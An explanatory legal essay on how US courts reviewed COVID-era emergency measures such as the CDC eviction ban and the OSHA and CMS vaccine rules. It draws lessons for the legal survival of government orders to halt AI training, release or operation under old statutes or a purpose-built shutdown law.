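# COVID-era court rulings on stretched emergency powers and what they mean for laws to halt AI

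## Emergency powers, AI halts and how courts review them

Emergency powers are powers that officials may legally use only in a crisis. In the United States most of them come from statutes. During the COVID-19 pandemic federal agencies and state governments relied on such statutes, some of them decades old, to stop evictions, close businesses, require vaccination and cancel debts. Many lawsuits against these measures failed, but between 2020 and 2023 courts blocked several of the largest measures, usually because the statute did not clearly grant the power officials claimed.

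In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to restrict two AI models, and in July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a dangerous AI system shut down. If courts review AI orders as they reviewed pandemic orders, an order to stop an AI system should be more likely to survive a court challenge under a law written for that purpose than under an old general one. How much more likely depends on who holds power in an emergency and on exactly what a court decides when it strikes a measure down.

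### Where the power comes from

Congress creates federal agencies by statute, and they have only the powers that statutes give them. The Supreme Court called agencies "creatures of statute" in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), a case about a vaccine-or-test rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. The president has some powers directly from the Constitution, but also needs a statute for most domestic measures.

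In a concurring opinion in the OSHA case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that state and local authorities have the "general power of governing", which includes considerable power over public health, while federal powers are "limited and divided". A state therefore does not need a specific grant of power in the federal Constitution to close restaurants. But its governor and health officers normally need authority from the state legislature, so a state court could strike down a governor's order without doubting that the state itself had the power to impose it.

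An emergency declaration only gives the executive access to powers that a legislature has already written into law. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) describes most of the federal ones as standby powers, which are dormant until the president formally declares a national emergency. A Senate committee counted some 470 emergency provisions in 1973. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which requires the president to declare the emergency formally and specify which statutes the government will use. *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018, last updated in 2024), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists 137 powers that a declaration may make available. A president who wanted to stop an AI system would need a power from that list, an ordinary statute or the Constitution.

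Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that arises mainly abroad and declare a national emergency over it before using the powers the act lists. These include blocking, regulating or prohibiting transactions in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on most imports. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. It based its decision on the powers listed in the act, not on whether the emergencies were real.

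Some emergency powers need no presidential declaration. OSHA may issue an emergency standard if it shows that employees face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. Such a requirement is a trigger, meaning an event or finding that a statute requires before an official may use a power. Triggers vary widely in strictness. The 1944 public health law behind the federal eviction ban required little more than the agency's own judgment that a measure was necessary to stop disease from spreading between states.

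### Two ways to lose

A challenger can defeat an emergency measure by showing either that the statute does not grant the power or that the Constitution forbids the measure, whatever the statute says. The government's options after a loss depend heavily on which ground the court accepts.

The eviction ban fell in the first way. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay. In *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court concluded that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its authority, and that Congress had to "specifically authorize" the ban if it was to continue. Courts often decide such disputes under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for action of vast economic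 or political significance. Congress can still enact the policy after a defeat on these grounds. It had imposed a narrower eviction ban by statute in March 2020, and the Court raised no objection to it. But Congress may decline to act, as it did in the summer of 2021 after being warned that the CDC's ban would need new legislation.

The second kind of defeat is harder to repair. In November 2020 the Supreme Court barred New York from enforcing caps of 10 and 25 people on religious services, because they probably violated the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise. The New York legislature could not have saved the caps by voting for them, so the state had to change the measure. Other constitutional objections leave the government more options. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule against a legislature handing its lawmaking power to the executive, a court can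 strike down the emergency statute itself, but the legislature may then be able to pass a tighter one. If the government has committed a taking, meaning a seizure or restriction of property for which the Constitution requires compensation, it may often keep the measure and pay the owner.

Both limits appear in the tariff case. Congress could amend IEEPA to permit tariffs on imports but not on exports, because the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court used this as one reason to read the statute narrowly. The same IEEPA clause covers importation and exportation, so reading it to include tariffs would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

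A legislature can't always fix unclear legal authority by granting the broadest possible powers, because such a grant may itself be unconstitutional. In his OSHA concurrence, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, Gorsuch argued that the workplace safety law did not clearly authorise the vaccine rule, and that if it had given OSHA that much discretion, it would probably have been an unconstitutional delegation. The three justices were not a majority, but a drafter who ignored their view would be taking a risk.

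Lawsuits mix these arguments. The *Summer 2026 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2026), which the *Yale Journal on Regulation* posted, lists four claims that challengers have made against President Trump's recent emergency actions: that no emergency existed, that the emergency did not justify the action, that the action violated a statute, and that it violated constitutional rights. The first two are mostly statutory claims, since a statute usually defines what counts as an emergency and what officials may do about it.

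Courts generally will not excuse a lack of statutory authority because the danger is grave. OSHA estimated that its rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000 hospitalisations in six months. The majority replied that weighing such benefits against the costs was a task for elected officials. The three dissenters thought that OSHA's statute plainly covered the rule, and that the Court was displacing the judgment of officials whose job was to respond to workplace health emergencies. In the eviction case the majority cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The government had believed the seizure was necessary "to avert a national catastrophe", but the Court held that this belief could not replace authorisation from Congress. Good evidence that an AI system is dangerous may therefore satisfy a statute's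 trigger for using a power, but it does not give officials a power that the statute lacks.

### Stays, injunctions and the emergency docket

Lawsuits take years, but emergencies require quick decisions, so much of the litigation is over what happens before the final ruling. An injunction is a court order that requires someone to do, or not do, a specific thing. A court can issue a preliminary injunction before it has decided who is right. A stay suspends a rule or a judgment while the case continues. When a party asks for a stay of a judgment, courts consider whether that party is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the stay, whether the stay will injure others, and whether a stay is in the public interest.

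A stay can help either side. In May 2021 a federal trial court ruled that the CDC's eviction ban was unlawful, but it stayed its own judgment during the appeal, so the ban continued. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay, and the Court refused 5–4 on June 29. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the first of the two eviction orders, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that he thought the ban was unlawful but would leave it in place because it had only a few weeks left. The CDC let the ban expire, then reimposed it in slightly narrower form three days later. The landlords returned to the Court on August 20. According to SCOTUSblog's record of the case, the Court had their application, the government's response and the landlords' reply within four days. It lifted the stay on August 26.

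The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) notes that lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but stayed their decisions. The tariffs therefore remained in force until the Supreme Court ruled against them in February 2026.

Requests like these reach the Supreme Court on its emergency docket, also known, more critically, as the shadow docket. In an ordinary case, the justices receive full briefs, often with submissions from outsiders, hear oral argument and publish a reasoned opinion. On the emergency docket, the briefs are shorter, the factual record may be thin, and the Court usually hears no argument and often gives no reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026).

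The eviction and OSHA cases both came up this way, but the Court handled them differently. It decided the eviction case without oral argument. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that it had acted "without full briefing or argument"; the majority answered that the parties had already briefed the case thoroughly, twice. In the OSHA case, the Court heard expedited argument on January 7, 2022, and suspended the rule six days later. The Court rarely hears argument on emergency applications. The Congressional Research Service cites a count by which a 2025 case was only the fourth since 1971 in which it did.

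In the OSHA ruling, the Court formally held only that the challengers were likely to win. The justices disagree about how much weight such a ruling deserves. Gorsuch wrote in 2025 that the reasoning in these decisions binds lower courts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the same year that the Court should not use the emergency docket to overrule or revise existing law. The question matters somewhat less for the pandemic rulings because Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the OSHA opinion in the tariff case, which the Court decided after full briefing and argument. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

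In practice, the decision to grant or refuse interim relief often settles a case because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, relief may be worth little if it comes late. That would probably hold for AI too. A company with a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) could win its case after two years, when the model was already obsolete.

### What an AI halt is

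An AI halt is a government order to stop training, releasing or running an AI system. An old statute may cover one of these acts but not another.

An order to stop training, the long computation that produces a model, reaches a developer before there is a product, so no customer loses a service. It is also the order that laws about exports or sales seem least likely to cover, since the developer has not yet sold anything or sent it abroad. An order against release applies to a finished model that the public cannot yet use, much like a refusal to license a new drug. An order to stop a running service takes away something customers already depend on. The losses begin at once and fall partly on people other than the developer, and a court would have to consider them when deciding whether to suspend the order. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained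 system, shutting down the developer's service leaves other people's copies running.

Summer 2026 produced an example of each legal route. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, telling it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying. The digital-policy project CADE stressed in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) that the directive itself had not ordered a general shutdown. The government did not publish the text, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relied on the company's description, according to which the order cited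 "national security authorities". This was an improvised halt, meaning an AI halt ordered under a statute that was not written for that purpose.

A halt statute expressly authorises an AI halt and sets its conditions. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would be one. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

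A court reviewing the Anthropic letter would first have to decide whether export law covers such an order. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, that question would mostly not arise. The company would instead argue that its system did not meet the bill's trigger, or that the Constitution forbids the order.

### The main rulings

Governments won some of these cases. The Court suspended the OSHA rule by a 6–3 vote, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's report, but on the same day it voted 5–4 to let a vaccine rule for health workers take effect. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the results mixed in *The Supreme Court's Vaccine Decisions Are a Blow to the Administrative State*. The table also includes one ruling from 1905 that governments relied on heavily in 2020, and one from 2025 that tested the nondelegation doctrine in a case that did not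 concern an emergency.

| Date | Case and court | Measure | Statute | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 20, 1905 | *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, US Supreme Court | Compulsory smallpox vaccination in Cambridge | Massachusetts vaccination law | 7–2 | Measure upheld |
| May 13, 2020 | *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, Wisconsin Supreme Court | Statewide stay-at-home order | State communicable disease law | 4–3 | Order unenforceable |
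| Oct 2, 2020 | *In re Certified Questions*, Michigan Supreme Court | Governor's continuing emergency orders | Emergency powers acts of 1945 and 1976 | 4–3 on the 1945 act; 7–0 on the 1976 act | No valid basis for the orders after April 30, 2020 |
| Nov 25, 2020 | *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, US Supreme Court | New York's caps on attendance at worship | None in dispute (First Amendment claim) | 5–4 | Injunction against the caps |
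| Mar 31, 2021 | *Fabick v. Evers*, Wisconsin Supreme Court | Governor's repeated emergency declarations | State emergency management law | 4–3 | Declaration unlawful |
| Aug 26, 2021 | *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*, US Supreme Court | CDC eviction ban | Public Health Service Act of 1944 | 6–3 | Stay lifted; ban ended |
| Jan 13, 2022 | *NFIB v. Department of Labor*, US Supreme Court | OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | 6–3 | Rule stayed |
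| Jan 13, 2022 | *Biden v. Missouri*, US Supreme Court | Vaccine rule for health workers | Medicare and Medicaid provisions of the Social Security Act | 5–4 | Rule allowed to take effect |
| Jun 30, 2023 | *Biden v. Nebraska*, US Supreme Court | Student-debt cancellation | HEROES Act of 2003 | 6–3 | Plan unlawful |
| Jun 27, 2025 | *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, US Supreme Court | Charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies | Telecommunications Act of 1996 | 6–3 | Charges upheld |
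| Feb 20, 2026 | *Learning Resources v. Trump*, US Supreme Court | Emergency tariffs | IEEPA (1977) | 6–3 | Tariffs unlawful |

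## The eviction moratorium and general words in old statutes

Congress imposed the first federal eviction ban of the pandemic in the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020. The ban protected tenants for 120 days if their homes were in federal assistance programmes or had federally backed loans. About 28% of renters lived in units with such loans, according to the CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020). The ban expired on July 24, 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

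The CDC issued its own ban on September 4, after an executive order directed it to consider such measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CDC's Federal Eviction Moratorium* (2021). The ban covered rented homes nationwide, except where state or local rules already protected tenants at least as well. Tenants had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they met an income limit (generally $99,000 a year for a single person), that they could not pay because of lost income or extraordinary medical costs, and that eviction would probably leave them homeless or in crowded housing. They still owed the rent, and landlords could still evict them for other reasons, such as damaging the property.

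The order was to end on December 31. Congress extended it by statute for one month and provided $25 billion in rental assistance. The CDC then extended it three more times on its own authority, finally to July 31, 2021.

By then courts disagreed about whether the ban was lawful. The trial judge in Washington, Dabney Friedrich, ruled against it but stayed her own judgment, and the appeals court there let the stay stand because it thought the government was likely to win. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears cases from Tennessee, had concluded the opposite in March. On June 24 the government told the Supreme Court that the CDC did not plan to extend the ban past July 31 unless the pandemic took an unexpected turn. Five days later the Court left the ban in place. The five votes came from Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan and Kavanaugh, according to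 The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Refuses to Vacate Stay of Order Invalidating CDC Eviction Moratorium*. But Kavanaugh warned that any extension past July would need "clear and specific congressional authorization (via new legislation)".

The White House at first accepted this. On July 29, 2021, its press secretary, Jen Psaki, expressed regret in a statement that the CDC could not extend the ban. On August 2 the White House added that the agency's director and her team had found no legal authority even for a narrower ban, limited to counties where the virus was spreading fast. The CDC issued such a ban the next day. The order, *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021), cited a rise in daily cases from 19,000 on July 1 to 103,000 on July 30. It was to run until October 3 and applied to counties with substantial or high transmission,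 which made up about 91% of all counties by mid-August.

President Biden conceded that most scholars thought the order was unlikely to survive, but said it would probably give states and cities more time to distribute rental aid (KQED, *CDC Issues New Eviction Ban for Most of the Country*). Friedrich found the new ban "virtually identical" to the old one, but held that the appeals court's earlier decision barred her from lifting the stay. The Supreme Court lifted it on August 26. This time Roberts and Kavanaugh did not join the three dissenters.

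### How the Court read the 1944 law

The CDC relied on section 264(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, which Congress enacted in 1944 as section 361 of the Public Health Service Act. Its first sentence is a general grant of power to make regulations that officials judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from abroad or between states. The second lists ways to carry out those regulations: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected or contaminated animals and articles, and "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". General words like these, attached to a list of specific powers, are called a catch-all clause. The wording is the same in PolicyRisk's *Title 42*, a more recent copy of the code, so the CDC would have the same text to work with in another pandemic.

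The government argued that the general grant made an eviction ban lawful if the CDC judged it necessary to control the virus. The majority, in an unsigned opinion, replied that the list showed what kinds of measures Congress had in mind. The listed measures all act directly on disease, by "identifying, isolating, and destroying the disease itself". The eviction ban was connected to the spread of disease between states only because some evicted tenants might move to another state, and some of those might be infected when they moved. The majority thought this "downstream connection" too remote.

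The CDC had good evidence for part of the chain from eviction to interstate spread. In a census survey, 32% of renters said they would move in with friends or relatives if evicted, and people who live with an infected person were about six times as likely to catch the virus as other close contacts. The CDC had much less evidence about movement between states, which the statute specifically concerns. About 15% of Americans' moves cross a state line, but that figure isn't limited to evictions, and the CDC acknowledged that data on interstate spread were limited. It also argued that infections within a state eventually spread to other states. That is plausible for a virus, but the same reasoning would give the agency power over almost anything that affects infection rates.

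The majority worried that the government had identified no limit on the CDC's power except the agency's own judgment of what was necessary. It asked whether the CDC could also require free grocery delivery to the sick, or free computers and high-speed internet for people working from home. Officials had rarely used the power before, and mostly to quarantine infected people or to ban the import or sale of animals that carried disease. A 1975 rule, for example, banned small turtles that carried salmonella.

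The majority added that even if the text had been ambiguous, the scale of the ban would have counted against the government under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for measures that large. The ban applied to at least four-fifths of the country, where 6 to 17 million renters were in danger of losing their homes. The two sides disputed the cost to landlords, so the majority used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental assistance as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact. It also cited criminal penalties of up to $250,000 and a year in jail, although under the CDC's original order the maximum fine for an individual was $100,000 unless the violation led to a death. The ban also interfered with the relationship between landlord and tenant, which state law normally governs, and the Court requires especially clear language for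 such interference.

The majority did not discuss the words "other measures", but the Sixth Circuit did in its March 2021 ruling in *Tiger Lily LLC*. It applied the rule of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), under which general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the items listed. The judges concluded that an eviction ban is not similar to inspection or fumigation.

By July the government had stopped relying on the catch-all clause and defended the ban under the general grant alone. Judge John Bush rejected that argument too, in *Tiger Lily, LLC v. HUD* (2021). He reasoned that if the grant already let officials do whatever they thought necessary, Congress had no need to mention fumigation or provide separately for detaining infected people. The government answered that Congress had listed inspections and similar measures because they might raise problems under the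 Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and so needed explicit authority. Bush was unpersuaded, noting that one of the two Supreme Court decisions the government cited came two years after the 1944 law and the other concerned a demand for corporate documents. He also warned that on the government's reading the CDC's director could "shut down entire industries as freely as she could ban evictions".

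The one-month extension gave the government a better argument. Congress had referred by name to an order issued under section 361, which looked like approval of the CDC's interpretation. Bush held that Congress had only made the order lawful until January 31, 2021, without changing what the 1944 law meant, so the later extensions had no legal basis.

### Breyer's dissent

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, read the general grant literally and thought it allowed an eviction ban if one was necessary to stop a disease from spreading. Such bans predated the 1944 law. Breyer cited a 1920 newspaper report that a health department had told landlords not to remove anyone suffering from influenza or pneumonia without its permission. He argued that if Congress had wanted to exclude measures like that, it would probably have said so.

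Breyer read the list as adding to the grant. A key drafter had told Congress in 1944 that the list was meant to "expressly authorize" inspections and other steps needed to enforce quarantines. In any case, the list ended with "other measures", which would be unusual wording for a limit on a power. He added that everyone agreed the law permitted quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than an eviction ban restricts landlords.

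The majority did not answer the quarantine comparison directly, and the rest of section 264 partly supports each side. Separate subsections allow officials to detain people only over diseases that the president has named in an executive order. For people already in the country, officials must also reasonably believe that they are infected and may spread the disease between states. Congress evidently spelled out the most intrusive powers deliberately, which helps the majority. But one of those subsections is written as a limit on what regulations under the section may do, which suggests that the general grant already covered detention, even though its list does not mention it.

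On the public interest, Breyer argued that the facts had changed since June, when fewer than 20% of counties would have met the new order's criteria. By late August more than 90% did, and the country had about 150,000 new cases a day. The landlords had told the Court in June that falling case numbers and effective vaccines left no health reason for the ban. Their losses were real, but tenants had to pay as much rent as they could, landlords could challenge a tenant's declaration in court, and Congress had provided more than $46.5 billion to cover unpaid rent. Breyer weighed those losses against research cited by the CDC that attributed over 433,000 cases and 10,000 deaths to the lifting of state eviction bans.

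That research compared states that had lifted their bans with states that had kept them, adjusting for testing, mask mandates and other measures. Sixteen weeks or more after a ban ended, death rates were about 5.4 times as high as in states that kept theirs (confidence interval 3.1 to 9.3). The figures come from before vaccines were widely available, so they are an uncertain guide to August 2021, but they are not trivial. The majority did not dispute them. It replied that many landlords had modest means and no guarantee of recovering their rent, that the government had had three more months to distribute aid, and that agencies may not act unlawfully even for good ends.

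Breyer also objected to the Court stepping in at all, because it was supposed to lift a lower court's stay only if that court had clearly erred, and appeals courts were divided on what the statute meant. Legal Planet's *Another Worrisome Signal from the Supreme Court* also complained about hasty decisions and added that what counts as "vast" significance seems somewhat subjective. Yet it found the result unsurprising, since the ban went far beyond any earlier use of the law and seemed to be aimed as much at renters' finances as at their health. The dissent has the stronger argument on the bare words of the general grant, but Breyer did not answer the free groceries example or explain where the CDC's power would end.

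### A catch-all clause in an AI law

Suppose a law lets an agency inspect, test and recall AI systems and "take other necessary measures" to prevent serious harm. After an alarming incident, the agency orders every developer in the country to stop training new models. The order would be an improvised halt even though the law is about AI, because Congress did not write it to stop training.

A court that followed the eviction ruling would ask what the listed powers have in common. Inspection, testing and recall all apply to a particular existing system, which the agency examines and takes out of use if it is dangerous. A nationwide stop would apply to models that do not exist yet, and to developers whose work nobody has found to be dangerous. Bush's point about redundancy applies too, since an agency that could stop all training would hardly need a separate power to recall one system. The judges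 would also ask where the power ended. If it allowed any measure that reduces the risk, the agency could close chip factories or cut off the electricity to data centres.

The government would have some advantages that it lacked in the eviction case. Training creates the hazard itself, so its link to harm is more direct than the link between an eviction and an infection in another state. States have traditionally governed leases, but not AI training. And Congress would at least have had AI in mind when it passed the law. Judges who read statutes as Breyer did might find that enough. But an order that stopped a whole industry would probably still fail. Comparing it with the powers listed in the law would work against the government even if the law were recent, and an order of that size would also need clear authorisation.

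A narrower order would have a better chance. If tests showed that one partly trained model could help someone build a biological weapon, ordering its developer to pause training would be much like a recall, because the agency would be acting on an identified system after finding a danger. For a nationwide stop, it would be safer for Congress to add the suspension of training to the list. If Congress only extended the agency's order for a month, as it did for the CDC, then on Bush's reasoning the stop would be lawful for that month, but the agency would have no more power afterwards than before.

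## Why the OSHA vaccine rule fell and the health-worker rule survived

On November 5, 2021, the Biden administration issued two vaccine rules. OSHA told employers with at least 100 workers to require them either to get vaccinated or to take a weekly test and wear a mask at work. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programmes for elderly, disabled and low-income Americans, told hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take its money to have their staff vaccinated. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the OSHA rule 6–3 and allowed the CMS rule 5–4.

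Seven of the nine justices treated the two rules alike. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan voted to keep both, and Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett voted to block both. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Neither wrote separately, so the Court's two unsigned opinions are the only explanation for the different results.

### OSHA's emergency power

OSHA normally makes rules slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 59 significant standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took almost eight years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022). The workplace safety law of 1970 provides a shortcut called an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect as soon as OSHA publishes it, without public comment. OSHA then has six months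 to replace it with a permanent rule. OSHA may use the shortcut only if it shows both "grave danger" to employees and a need for the standard.

Courts had rarely accepted that OSHA met both tests. Before the pandemic the agency had issued nine emergency standards. Challengers took six of them to court, and only the 1978 standard on acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical, survived in full. Courts blocked or struck down the standards on pesticides, diving, benzene and asbestos, and removed two of the fourteen chemicals from a standard on carcinogens.

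In 1984 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied the tests to OSHA's asbestos standard. It accepted that the gravity of a danger was a policy decision for OSHA, but found too little support for the agency's estimate that exposure over the six months the standard would last would eventually kill 80 workers. It also thought the standard unnecessary, partly because existing rules required respirators. OSHA had argued that those rules were hard to enforce, but the court said this hardly justified using the agency's most drastic power.

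OSHA issued its next emergency standard in June 2021, requiring health-care employers to adopt COVID-19 plans and take precautions such as distancing and better ventilation. It withdrew most of that standard in December because it had not finished a permanent rule within six months. The vaccine rule was much broader. OSHA estimated that it covered 84.2 million workers, and employers who wilfully broke it faced fines of up to $136,532.

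### Occupational risk and everyday risk

The Supreme Court asked whether the 1970 law plainly authorised a measure of this size, and did not decide whether COVID-19 was a grave danger or whether the rule was necessary. It concluded that the law lets OSHA set workplace safety standards, "not broad public health measures". The majority relied on the law's repeated references to "occupational" hazards and the safety of "employees". COVID-19 also spreads at home, in schools and at sporting events, so the majority compared it to crime and air pollution, which people face both at work and elsewhere. If OSHA could regulate any danger people face at work, it could regulate most of daily life. *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit*, from the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, says the Court held that OSHA cannot use the workplace as a proxy for protecting the entire country.

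The rule's design made this objection easier to accept. The rule treated lifeguards like meatpackers, although their exposure was very different. It exempted people who worked only outdoors, but OSHA estimated that just 9% of landscapers and groundskeepers would qualify. The majority also pointed out that a vaccination, unlike most workplace precautions, "cannot be undone at the end of the workday", quoting Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit, who had argued against the rule at an earlier stage.

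OSHA had adopted nothing similar in its fifty years, and the Senate had voted to disapprove the rule in December. Justice Gorsuch thought a power this broad would probably be unconstitutional. He also noted that less than two years earlier, OSHA had told a federal court that its emergency power did not cover "sweeping health standards" affecting workers' lives outside the workplace.

The three dissenters replied that the law covers any grave danger employees face at work, even if they also face it elsewhere. OSHA has long had rules on fire, faulty wiring, noise and drinking water, which can be dangerous outside work too. The dissenters also disputed that the risk at work was ordinary, because workers spend hours indoors together and usually can't choose whom they sit or stand next to. OSHA had collected hundreds of reports of workplace outbreaks in shops, offices, construction sites and factories.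 In March 2021 Congress had given the agency $100 million to protect workers from COVID-19. The majority answered that the funding law did not address a vaccine rule, which the president announced six months later.

The dissenters have the better reading of the text, and even some who agreed with the result thought so. In *A Major Question of Power*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2022) called the majority's interpretation strained. He would have blocked the rule because the danger was not "grave" in the sense Congress meant. By late 2021 any adult could get a free vaccine, and the government conceded in court that its finding of grave danger covered only unvaccinated workers. Somin argued that if easily avoided dangers counted as grave, so would a car in the staff car park, for anyone who refused to step out of its way. His argument avoids the difficult task of separating risks at work from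 risks elsewhere. But many safety rules protect people who could have protected themselves, so accepting his argument might have weakened OSHA's emergency power in other ways.

### The narrower rule OSHA never issued

The majority said that "targeted regulations are plainly permissible" where features of a job or workplace make the virus especially dangerous. Its examples were researchers who work with the virus and people in particularly crowded or cramped workplaces. An emergency standard for meatpacking plants alone would therefore have had a much better chance. OSHA had reports of outbreaks on factory assembly lines and could have argued that the job itself caused the crowding there. It would still have had to prove grave danger and necessity, the tests its earlier standards had failed.

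OSHA withdrew the vaccine rule on January 25, 2022, keeping it only as a proposal for a permanent standard. Somin observed that summer that the administration had not drafted a narrower rule, although supporters had described the original as desperately needed. He also noted that the majority had not said how much greater a risk must be at work before OSHA may act, so the threshold might be 10%, 5% or 2%. An agency drafting a targeted rule would have to guess, and would do best to choose workplaces where the risk was much greater than elsewhere.

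### The condition on Medicare and Medicaid money

Congress lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes CMS, set conditions for facilities that want Medicare and Medicaid money, so CMS did not need an emergency power. For hospitals, these conditions include any requirements he "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of their patients, and the law has similar wording for most other types of facility. The vaccine rule added one condition to a long list. It allowed medical and religious exemptions and did not cover staff who worked entirely from home. A facility that ignored it could face fines, then lose payments for new patients, and finally lose its place in the programmes.

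In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court majority thought the health-worker rule fitted "neatly within the language of the statute", which is about the safety of people receiving care. In many facilities at least 35% of staff were unvaccinated. The Secretary had data showing that unvaccinated staff were more likely to spread the virus, and many of the patients were old or already ill. He had also found that some patients were avoiding necessary care for fear of catching the virus from staff.

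The majority also relied on what the department had done before. Its existing conditions covered infection control, the transport of organs for transplant and the training of dieticians, who needed 900 hours of supervised practice. Missouri, one of the states that sued, conceded at argument that the Secretary could make staff wear gloves, sterilise instruments and wash their hands at set intervals. Requiring vaccination went further than these rules, but health workers commonly have to be vaccinated against diseases such as hepatitis B and measles. The Secretary explained that CMS had not required those vaccinations largely because states already did.

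Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the hospital provision was a catch-all clause at the end of a definition of "hospital", after items such as round-the-clock nursing, clinical records and bylaws. He argued that the clause should cover only similar requirements, the principle the Sixth Circuit had applied to the CDC's eviction ban, and that compulsory vaccination was plainly different. He also argued that Congress had said so when it wanted to authorise a vaccine mandate, as it did for Peace Corps volunteers. He added that Congress had not mentioned health and safety in the statutes for five of the fifteen types of facility. The majority replied that those five employed less than 3% of the workers covered.

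Thomas's argument about the list is serious, because the same reasoning had helped to defeat the eviction ban a few months earlier. The majority answered it mainly by citing the department's long practice, and Thomas objected that an agency's own regulations can't prove what Congress authorised. But CMS relied on a narrower clause than the CDC had. The CDC's clause set no clear limit on whom the agency could regulate, while the hospital clause covers only facilities that join the programmes, and only measures that protect their patients. The other items on the list aren't purely administrative, because, as Somin pointed out, nursing cover and good records also protect patients. General words can evidently support a large measure if they state a purpose and apply in a limited setting.

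Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before issuing it, unless they have "good cause" to skip this step. CMS skipped it, saying that delay would endanger patients. In a separate dissent, Justice Alito objected that vaccines had been widely available for ten months and that CMS had issued the rule almost two months after President Biden announced it. The majority accepted that CMS needed to act before winter and did not think two months excessive for a 73-page rule. But four justices disagreed, so an agency that waits months before issuing an emergency rule without taking comments risks losing in court.

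### How much separates the two rules

| | OSHA rule | CMS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's mission | Safety of employees at work | Health and safety of patients in funded facilities |
| Past practice | Emergency standards on hazards such as asbestos; no vaccine mandate | Detailed conditions, including infection control; no vaccine mandate for staff |
| Breadth | About 84 million workers in nearly every industry | About 10 million health workers |
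| Fit with the hazard | Same duties for high-risk and low-risk jobs | Staff who could infect vulnerable patients |
| Leverage | Fines on employers | Fines and loss of federal money |

Some of these contrasts are weaker than the Court suggested. Neither agency had ever ordered workers to be vaccinated. The majority counted that against OSHA but excused it for CMS because the Secretary had "never had to address an infection problem of this scale", which was also true of OSHA. A vaccination is also as permanent for a nurse as for a shop assistant. Thomas used a similar remark by Sutton to make this point against the CMS rule, and the majority did not respond. It also did not mention the major questions doctrine, although a mandate for 10 million people is significant.

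Critics of the OSHA ruling thought both rules should have survived. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argued that Congress had given OSHA the authority to protect workers and that the Court was wrong to block the agency. In *Vaccine requirement upheld, but only in health care facilities*, the American Medical Association welcomed the decision on health workers but said it was "deeply disappointed" by the OSHA ruling.

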